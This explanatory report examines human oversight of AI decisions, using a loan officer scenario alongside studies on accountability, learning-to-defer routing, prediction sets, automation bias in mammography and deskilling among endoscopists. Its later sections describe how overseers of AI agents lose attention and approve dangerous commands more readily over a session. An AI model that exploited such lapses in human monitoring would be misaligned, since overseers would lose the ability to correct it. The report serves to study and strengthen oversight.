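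The experiment in *Check the box!* (2023) comes closer to the loan officer's job. In each of two rounds, 93 people, mostly students, chose five of ten job applicants using a dashboard with three planted errors. One group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. They reported feeling more responsible than the control group but didn't check significantly more. In the first round they opened 10.5 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8.3 in the control group. People who had instead read a warning about system errors opened 15.2, a significant increase.

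Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices, but the control group already picked about four of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement. Still, reminding bank officers of their responsibility may change how they feel without changing what they read. Telling them where the system goes wrong seems more useful.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

Accountability also depends on what the forum asks about. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. Lerner and Tetlock also concluded that people are more likely to think carefully when the audience cares about how they decide than when it cares about a particular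 outcome.

Most of that research concerned people's judgements without machines, and the automation experiments don't directly compare accountability for process with accountability for outcomes. The students in the flight task benefited from being held accountable for accuracy, an outcome, but the correct response there was always known. A bank rarely learns that a refusal was wrong, so a loan officer judged by visible outcomes could have to explain two bad loans but never 30 mistaken refusals.

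Judging the process is fairer in such a case. The bank can ask whether he opened the relevant pages, noticed the gap in income and had a good reason for his decision. But he may learn to look careful by opening every page for ten seconds and pasting in the same three sentences. A sensible compromise is to judge individual decisions by process and use outcomes over hundreds of files to check whether the process works.

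### When agreement is the safe choice

If officers know that their manager prefers the system's answer, accountability can make them agree with it more. Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the personal cost of wrongly agreeing and *O* the personal cost of wrongly overriding. Agreeing has an expected cost of *pA* and overriding one of (1 − *p*)*O*, so he protects himself by overriding only if:

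*p* > *O*/(*O* + *A*)

If a wrong override and a wrong confirmation are equally bad for the officer, he overrides once he thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override is nine times as bad for him, he has to be more than 90% sure that the system is wrong. An officer who is 80% sure that the courier's refusal is a mistake would then confirm it, even though he has read the file carefully and understood it. More training would not help, because he already knows the refusal is probably wrong.

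*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly traces systematic overreliance to badly aligned incentives, which would affect even perfectly rational, fully informed people. It proposes changing the incentives instead of the training or the explanations. A hospital could create the reverse problem by disciplining radiologists only for bleeds they missed after agreeing with the AI. *A* would then be much larger than *O*, and the radiologists would override the AI too readily.

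The audience's opinion of algorithms may matter as well. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who have to justify their figures to others may favour an algorithm because they expect the audience to value its objectivity. But accountable people also examine advice more critically, so an algorithm's known errors could put them off using it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the audience. An experiment registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, due to run until December 2027, varies people's trust in an AI forecasting tool and their accountability for its errors.

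### Records, reviews and appeals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and complex technology makes it harder to say who was responsible. A *decision log* keeps the information needed for that account. In the courier's case, it should contain the data the system used, the system's exact version and score, what the officer's screen displayed, and the officer's decision, reasons and time spent. Without a record of the display, the bank can't tell whether he ignored the note or the software didn't show it. In an involved interaction, the log also needs every question and answer in order.

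Somebody then has to read the logs, including those for decisions where the officer agreed with the system. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where software records diagnoses for audit and a senior radiologist reviews them. If the system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 files, the officer who catches half of its errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs makes 77 overrides, 50 right and 27 wrong. An audit of overrides alone would find his 27 mistaken changes but miss the 50 errors he let through.

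His 923 agreements include those 50 errors, so a random sample of 100 should contain about five. From five errors, the bank would estimate that he missed about 46 in total, a catch rate of roughly 52%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. Reviewers should judge each file before they see the system's recommendation or the officer's decision, or they may repeat his mistake.

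Each part of the process needs a named owner with the power to change it. The officer can answer for how he read the file, and the operations manager for the daily target. The provider can answer for the model, and the head of credit for the decision to use it and for the approval threshold. Gaube and colleagues warn against structures that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it. Naming the officer as owner of the whole decision would create such a structure.

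Incident reports let an overseer tell these owners about a fault that affects more than one file. An officer who has just confirmed five mistaken refusals may keep quiet if reporting them would count against him. US aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A bank could likewise promise not to discipline officers for honest mistakes they report, while still investigating concealment and recklessness.

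Appeals give the courier a forum of her own, provided that the reviewer can question the officer and the system's owners as well as change the result. Successful appeals also show the bank some of its mistaken refusals, whereas loan defaults reveal only mistaken approvals. Many people who could appeal never do, so the bank shouldn't treat the number of successful appeals as the number of mistakes. But if six appeals in a month succeed because parental leave explained a gap in income, the bank has good reason to search its records for other applicants with the same gap.

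## Competence matching, or which decisions go to people and which to AI

A bank officer who checks every file spends most of his day on files the system would have got right without him. Under competence matching, the bank would let the system decide the files it judges more accurately than he does and give him the rest. The bank would have to sort the files before anyone knows the right answers, which is difficult.

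### Lists of what each does better

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from particular cases, and making judgements. Machines were better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, and doing several things at once. Such lists became a standard tool for *function allocation*, or dividing work between people and machines.

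A loan decision needs both calculation and judgement. A bank that followed Fitts would give the calculation to its system and the judgement to its officer, but who does better varies from one application to the next. The system may be better at assessing a teacher with ten years of steady income, and the officer at assessing a courier with a four-month gap.

Lists of which decisions go to people and which to AI also go out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of graduate-level science on which experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best AI model scored 39% in late 2023. About a year later, the best models had overtaken the experts. On GAIA, a set of questions meant to be simple for people and hard for AI, people scored 92% in 2023 and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but AI systems have improved substantially since. These scores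 are poor evidence of how well AI handles loan files, but the bank can't assume that last year's division of work is still right.

### When to pass a case to a person

*Deferral* means that the AI system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Let *a* be the estimated probability that the AI is right about a file, and *b* the estimated probability that the officer is right. Let *k* be the cost of the officer's time divided by the cost of a wrong decision. The system should defer when:

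*b* − *a* > *k*

If reading a file costs £10 and a wrong decision costs £500, *k* is 0.02. If the officer is 85% likely to get a file right and the AI is 78% likely, the file goes to the officer. If the AI's figure were 84%, the AI would decide, because the officer's one-point advantage would save an average of £5, less than the £10 cost of reading the file.

A bank with a fixed number of officers can instead rank files by *b* − *a* and give the officers as many as they have time to read. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) chose a low deferral rate for a system that checks photographs from the Serengeti for animals. Deferring 1% of the photographs to people would leave them about 1,000 a month to check instead of 109,000, or at most three hours' work instead of 302.

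An older approach, rejection learning, passes a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence is below a fixed level. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) points out that this ignores how well the person would decide. Suppose a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group and the model's are less so, the model should pass on fewer of that group's cases.

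Estimating *b* is hard because the officer's advantage often comes from information the system doesn't have, such as the note about parental leave. The system can still learn from past files that officers do better when income drops for a few months and then recovers. It can then defer all such files to an officer, including some that contain no note.

### Training the predictor and the router together

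*Learning to defer* trains a *predictor*, which decides cases, and a *router*, which sends each case to either the predictor or a person. The obvious method is to train the predictor by itself, estimate how often the person is right on each kind of case, and compare that with how often the predictor is right.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how training a model separately from the router, which assigns cases to the model or the expert, can fail. In its example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and a simple model can learn the smaller group but not both. A model trained alone is fitted to all the cases and probably fits neither group well. If it is trained together with the router, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. Mozannar and Sontag expect such gains to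 be greatest when data are scarce or the model is limited, so a bank with a powerful model and millions of past loans may gain less.

Their method treats "defer" as another possible answer, alongside "approve" and "refuse". For each past case, training raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the person got the case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores of "approve" and "refuse" become proportional to the probability that each is correct, and the score of "defer" to the probability that the person is right. The system picks the answer with the highest score.

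Suppose refusal is right with probability 0.70, approval with probability 0.30, and the officer with probability 0.85. Dividing each by their sum, 1.85, gives scores of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46. The officer's score is the highest, so the system defers to the officer. Minimising wrong decisions directly is computationally hard, but Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising their substitute leads to the same rule.

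For each past case, the training needs the information the system had, the right answer, and the person's own decision. Few banks have such records. The right answer is missing for refused applicants, and if officers saw the AI's recommendation first, their decisions don't show how they judge alone. The bank would need officers to decide a sample of files without the recommendation.

Madras and colleagues also had difficulty obtaining real decisions, and simulated the decision-makers in their experiments. They suggest that data could come from many people, but a router trained that way learns about a typical officer, who may differ from the one on duty. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions to several experts with different costs, which could let a bank choose between a junior officer and a senior underwriter. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional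 Advice* (2026) cites other methods that handle missing expert decisions and control how the work is divided.

Developers could also train AI systems to focus on information people aren't already using, as the economist Alex Moehring suggested to MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy.

### What good routing is worth

Suppose the bank has 1,000 files, 700 routine and 300 unusual. The AI is right on 95% of the routine files and 70% of the unusual ones, while officers are right on 88% and 85%.

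| Who decides | Routine files right | Unusual files right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 665 | 210 | 875 |
| Officers alone | 616 | 255 | 871 |
| AI takes routine files, officers take unusual ones | 665 | 255 | 920 |
| The same, with a fifth of each kind misrouted at random | 655 | 246 | 901 |

Sending every routine file to the AI and every unusual one to the officers produces 45 more correct decisions than using the AI alone. A manager who compared only average accuracy would see little reason to divide the work, because the AI and the officers are almost equally accurate overall. If a fifth of the files are misrouted, officers get 140 routine files, the AI keeps 60 unusual ones, and the gain falls from 45 correct decisions to 26.

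Routing still beats the AI alone until the router sends nearly half the files to the wrong place. But the officers now read 380 files instead of 300 for a smaller gain, so each extra correct decision takes about 15 files instead of 7. At £10 a file, each one costs about £145 instead of £67. Routing is still worthwhile if a wrong decision costs £500, but not if it costs £100.

Real routing mistakes are unlikely to be random, because a router will tend to send the AI unusual files that look routine. The AI may do especially badly on those files.

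In principle, the two could achieve more than 920. If their errors were unrelated within each kind of file, someone who always knew which of them was right would reach about 982, but nobody knows that in advance. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that people can calculate whether a person and an AI together outperform either alone only once the right answers are known. Such a result describes past cases, and researchers know little about how well it holds after the AI is updated.

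### Letting the AI narrow the options

A *conformal prediction set* is a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. Sterz and colleagues describe a scheme in which the system decides the case if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to sort skin lesions into five diagnoses. It runs the AI on 1,000 past lesions with known diagnoses and finds the score that the correct diagnosis reached in 95% of them, with a small correction for the size of the sample. If that score is 0.08, every diagnosis that scores at least 0.08 for a new lesion goes into a set of possible diagnoses. If "harmless mole" scores 0.96 and nothing else reaches 0.08, the AI decides. If "harmless mole" scores 0.55 and "melanoma" 0.38, a doctor chooses between them.

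The 95% is an average over all lesions, and it depends on new lesions resembling the old ones. Suppose 600 of the next 1,000 sets contain only one diagnosis. All 50 expected errors could be among those 600, and the AI would be wrong in about 8% of the cases no doctor sees.

Some designs don't let the doctor choose a diagnosis outside the set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that good results would otherwise depend on her understanding when to leave the set. Sterz and colleagues report that the restriction improves accuracy on certain tasks. It also removes part of her control, because she can't choose a diagnosis missing from the set even if she recognises it.

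*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes a design by Babbar and colleagues that combines prediction sets with learned deferral. It defers when a particular expert is likely to be more accurate than the model. A loan decision has only two possible answers, "approve" and "refuse", so a set containing both amounts to a deferral.

### Deferral in breast screening and fact-checking

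Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published CoDoC, a well-known early medical system, in 2023. It was an add-on to an existing diagnostic AI. It learned from past cases which ranges of the AI's scores were ones where clinicians had been more accurate than the AI, and it passed new cases in those ranges to clinicians. On records from British breast screening, it reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. These results used opinions that clinicians had already given, so they don't show how clinicians would judge cases that CoDoC passed to them.

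In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested deferral with people making new decisions. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw that probability for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide in those cases and people decide the rest.

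In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five designs:

| Design | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

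The best design scored 1.6 percentage points higher than the AI alone and 2.6 points higher than people who saw every AI estimate. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's estimates for the statements deferred to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements well between people and AI rather than having both work on the same one.

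Participants relied on the AI too little, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI's information would have added only 0.1.

Radiologists in an earlier experiment seemed to have the opposite problem. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the finding that they gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and didn't allow for the overlap between the two. The recommendation was similar, though: each case should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help, unless people can correct these mistakes.

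### Confident mistakes

A router that defers to people only when the AI's confidence is low never sends them the AI's high-confidence errors. In the fact-checking experiment, statements that the AI gave a 90% probability of being true counted as true, and about one in ten of them was false. Deferring these statements to people would have led to more errors, because people were less accurate on them than the AI. Even a good division of work therefore leaves some confident errors uncorrected.

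Margondai and colleagues report that when language models state how sure they are, the figure tends to be between 80% and 100% whether or not the answer is right. A router that sent cases to a person only when confidence was below 75% would therefore send almost none. The bank needs calibrated scores before it chooses a cut-off.

The bank can also have officers read a random sample of the files the AI would otherwise decide. If 70% of its 200,000 applications a year are routine and the AI decides 95% of those correctly, a 1% sample would contain 1,400 files, about 70 of which the AI would get wrong. The officers would see only about 1% of the AI's errors on routine files. But the bank could learn from the sample that officers should decide files with a temporary drop in income, which it would never learn if the AI decided every routine file.

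### Only the difficult cases

Cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too. Individual volunteers who labelled the Serengeti photographs were right about 96% of the time. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people recruited online 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, chosen so that it was right about half of them. With no information about the AI, these people were right only 58.4% of the time. On photographs the AI got wrong, they did little better than chance.

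Some of that drop may reflect the different participants, but an overseer's accuracy on ordinary cases does not reliably predict *b*. Suppose the bank's officers get 88% of routine files right, and the bank gives them the unusual files because it assumes they will do about as well on those. If they get only 60% of the unusual files right, the bank gets 845 correct decisions, 30 fewer than if the AI had decided every file.

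Difficult cases also take longer. Bondi and colleagues allow five to ten seconds for a difficult photograph and one second for an easy one. A bank that sends its officer only unusual files can't keep his target at 60 a day, and he may forget what an ordinary application looks like.

### Knowing that the AI was unsure

Calculations like CoDoC's assume that people judge a deferred case as they would without AI, but in Bondi and colleagues' experiment they didn't. Participants' accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.9% when they were told that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered accuracy, since they followed it more when they were unsure, and the AI had often got those photographs wrong. Participants did best when they were told about the deferral but not shown the prediction.

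Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that a similar message could do harm. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. Each patient had acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once, and the AI predicted each of three causes separately. In place of the AI's wrong predictions, and a few right ones, some clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them.

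On those causes, clinicians' treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the AI's predictions, and 55% when they saw the message instead. The message recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who saw it failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. Their rate of unnecessary treatment was about the same as without AI, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to treat.

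They may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, though all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. Missed treatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory because the study was too small to compare subgroups formally. The clinicians who had used such a tool were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

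In the wildlife experiment the AI passed on the whole decision, while in the medical one it passed on part of a decision and still showed its view of the rest. A bank that gives its officer a complete file is closer to the wildlife experiment. If the screen shows that the courier's debts and payment record are fine and the officer judges only her income, the bank is closer to the medical one. Either way, the bank should measure *b* with the screen its officers will use.

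### When the AI is better on every kind of case

Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on unusual files from 70% to 90%. The AI alone now gets 935 of the 1,000 files right, and giving the unusual ones to officers would reduce that to 920. The deferral rule therefore leaves every file with the AI.

In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how a better AI would change fact-checking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of statements correctly with web access. Using people's results from the first stage, they predict that the best division would still give people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points over Sol alone, and having people decide every statement with Sol's estimate would lower it to 83.0%. Of the 20 apparent Sol errors they checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous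 answers in the database. Sol is therefore probably more accurate than its score, and the 0.4-point gain may not be real.

How finely the bank divides the cases also affects whether the AI is better on every kind. The AI could be right on 90% of unusual files but on only 6 of the 10 in which parental leave explains a drop in income. If officers get 9 of those 10 right, sending them the files would get three more decisions right. Three decisions in 1,000 barely change the average, but they affect people who would otherwise lose a loan because they had a child. Ferrario and colleagues point out that good overall accuracy can hide failures in particular groups. A bank that keeps dividing its files will eventually find some group in which officers look better by luck, so it should confirm the difference on new files before it changes the routing.

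If officers are no more accurate than the AI on any group, the bank has no reason to send them files for the sake of accuracy. It may still want an officer to hear the courier out, but that would be pointless if he could never change the result. The bank could let him change it when she provides relevant information that the system didn't have, since the AI's better record comes from cases decided without such information.

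## Keeping overseers skilled and attentive

Sending unusual files to loan officers helps only if the officers judge those files well, and still do after years of working with the system. Competence matching therefore covers both the overseer's skill and the division of cases. A bank's measurements of its officers' accuracy may be out of date a year later, because both the officers and the AI have changed.

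### What an overseer needs to know

The officer has to know lending well enough to recognise what a four-month gap in income might mean and which document would settle the question. He also has to know how the system fails, for example by treating every fall in income alike. Finally, he has to know his own limits, such as which kinds of applicant he tends to misjudge and when his attention drops in the afternoon.

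An officer can have some of this knowledge without the rest. A veteran lender who is new to the software may check its arithmetic, which is always right, and skip the notes the software can't use. A developer who knows the software well may not know what a courier normally earns. Officers probably find their own limits hardest to learn, because they almost never find out which refusals they were wrong to confirm. EU law requires overseers to be competent, but that requirement doesn't give them the feedback they would need.

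### Why rare errors are hard to catch

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep paying attention when very little happens. Bainbridge's plant operators could sustain it for only about half an hour while watching dials. A loan officer has more to do, but if the system is nearly always right, carefully reading the fortieth file of the day will almost never change the outcome.

Rare errors also give him little chance to learn. Suppose he reviews 60 files a day and the system is wrong in 1% of them. In a month of 20 working days, he encounters about 12 errors. If one error in ten involves parental leave, he encounters roughly one of those a month, and if he catches half of all errors, he catches a parental leave error about every two months. With an error rate of 0.1%, he would catch one about every 17 months.

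An officer is right to want stronger evidence before he overrides a better system, but he may stop opening the notes, and then he can't weigh the evidence in them.

Operators also lose *situation awareness* as they move from doing the work to monitoring it, according to Mitchell and colleagues, who describe this awareness as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings. An officer who assesses an application himself builds a picture of the applicant's finances as he reads. If he gets a finished score instead, he has to build that picture before he can disagree. Aviation research that Margondai and colleagues summarise found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next, all of which an overseer needs to do.

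A better AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 job applications with help from an AI. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the lower-quality one. The experiment predates today's systems, and the result can't hold at every level of accuracy, since a recruiter who copies a nearly perfect AI will also be nearly perfect.

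### How much experience protects

A 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites shows how far expertise helps when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to place mammograms in standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

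| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. A hospital that looked only at those cases could conclude that a trainee was as good an overseer as someone with 15 years of practice. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the less experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but there were only five of them, and they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

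The figures compare mammograms with right and wrong AI suggestions, so they don't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone. A 2026 pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Overseers can therefore catch far fewer of an AI's errors than their accuracy when working alone would suggest.

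The AI's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. Readers correctly cleared the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged 39% of the time with its help and 21% without. Readers can examine a marked area and reject it, but no mark draws their attention to a cancer the AI missed. A loan officer who read only the entries a system highlighted as suspicious would likewise miss any problem it failed to highlight.

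Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the missed cancers, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That drop is small compared with the 32-point fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Every reader did the unaided round first, so other differences between the rounds could have affected the results. Two-thirds of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and the AI was wrong about nearly half of them. Neither experiment therefore tested whether readers stay alert when errors are rare.

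### The Polish endoscopists

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through leaving the task to a machine. The best-known evidence of it among doctors who use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

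Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

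A before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell after the AI arrived, but not whether the AI or something else that changed that winter caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons missing from the records, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

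*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) adds that the study doesn't make clear how all the later patients ended up in the group without AI. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Advanced adenomas tend to be larger, though, so even a less attentive doctor might notice them.

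The detection rate on days with AI is harder to interpret. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% at the same clinics before they had any AI, although that difference could be chance. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would also explain it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse and the AI made up only part of the loss. In that case, trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI may overestimate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group are used to having it. Data from similar clinics that never introduced AI would help decide between these explanations, because a similar fall there would suggest that the patients or the season were responsible.

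Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost an ability. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call it "skill reallocation". Once the AI reliably watches for growths, doctors may spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what a growth is. They consider this harmful only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Under either explanation, the fall is just as bad for patients examined without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

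### What later studies found

Two later studies found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI held steady among doctors who started with low detection rates and improved among those who started with high ones. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

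Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but their rates before and after AI were about the same once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors.

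This result is less reassuring than it looks. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so it doesn't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and some did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it when Pedersen and colleagues measured them again. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks might miss growths on a day without them, then recover once the marks are gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary in this way. The problem would then be attention rather than lost skill, and a bank whose officers switch between files with and without recommendations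 would have reason to check for it.

### People who never learn the task

Some evidence supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill people need to oversee a coding agent.

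Because participants were randomly assigned to use the AI or not, the trial is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish comparison. But it measured what people learned from one task, not what they knew a year later. Lenharo reports that accountants who lost an automated system after relying on it for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

AI doesn't always hinder learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. The type of help may matter, because an AI that marks a spot on the bowel wall leaves the trainee to look at it and decide what it is, while a coding assistant can supply the whole answer.

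### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." To check an AI agent, a user needs critical judgement, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. People keep these abilities by using them, so the more work the agent does, the less able its user becomes to judge its next proposal. Approval fatigue makes this worse, because a user who has stopped reading prompts isn't practising judgement either.

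Margondai and colleagues' position paper relies on other people's measurements. In one study it cites, researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, but Margondai and colleagues point to a published comment documenting problems with the analysis. They also cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. This is a correlation, and it may be that people who think less critically trust AI more.

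These studies concern people who used AI to do a task. None measured how the share of an agent's errors that overseers catch changes over months. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes closer, since testers refused fewer of them late in a session. But the testers may only have been tired, and may have recovered by the next day. The claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of ability is therefore an inference, though Bainbridge's argument and the accountants' experience make it plausible.

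Experience with earlier tools gives some reason to doubt that using AI erodes people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to oversee, but not that overseeing them makes people worse at it. Someone who reads an agent's code closely every day might become a better reader of code. Much depends on whether the job requires overseers to exercise judgement or lets them approve actions without it.

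### Training on errors and planting them

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Most of the proposed remedies are sensible but have little direct evidence to support them.

One is to train overseers on the system's known errors. The bank could show its officers 50 past files, some with correct recommendations and some with each common type of mistake, and tell them the right answer after each. Officers who see only mistakes may just learn to object more. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment instead started with ten correct suggestions in a row, and a software demonstration that shows only successes could have the same effect. The best support for this kind of training is indirect. In *Check the box!*, people who read a warning about system errors opened more pages of evidence,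 but their choices didn't significantly improve.

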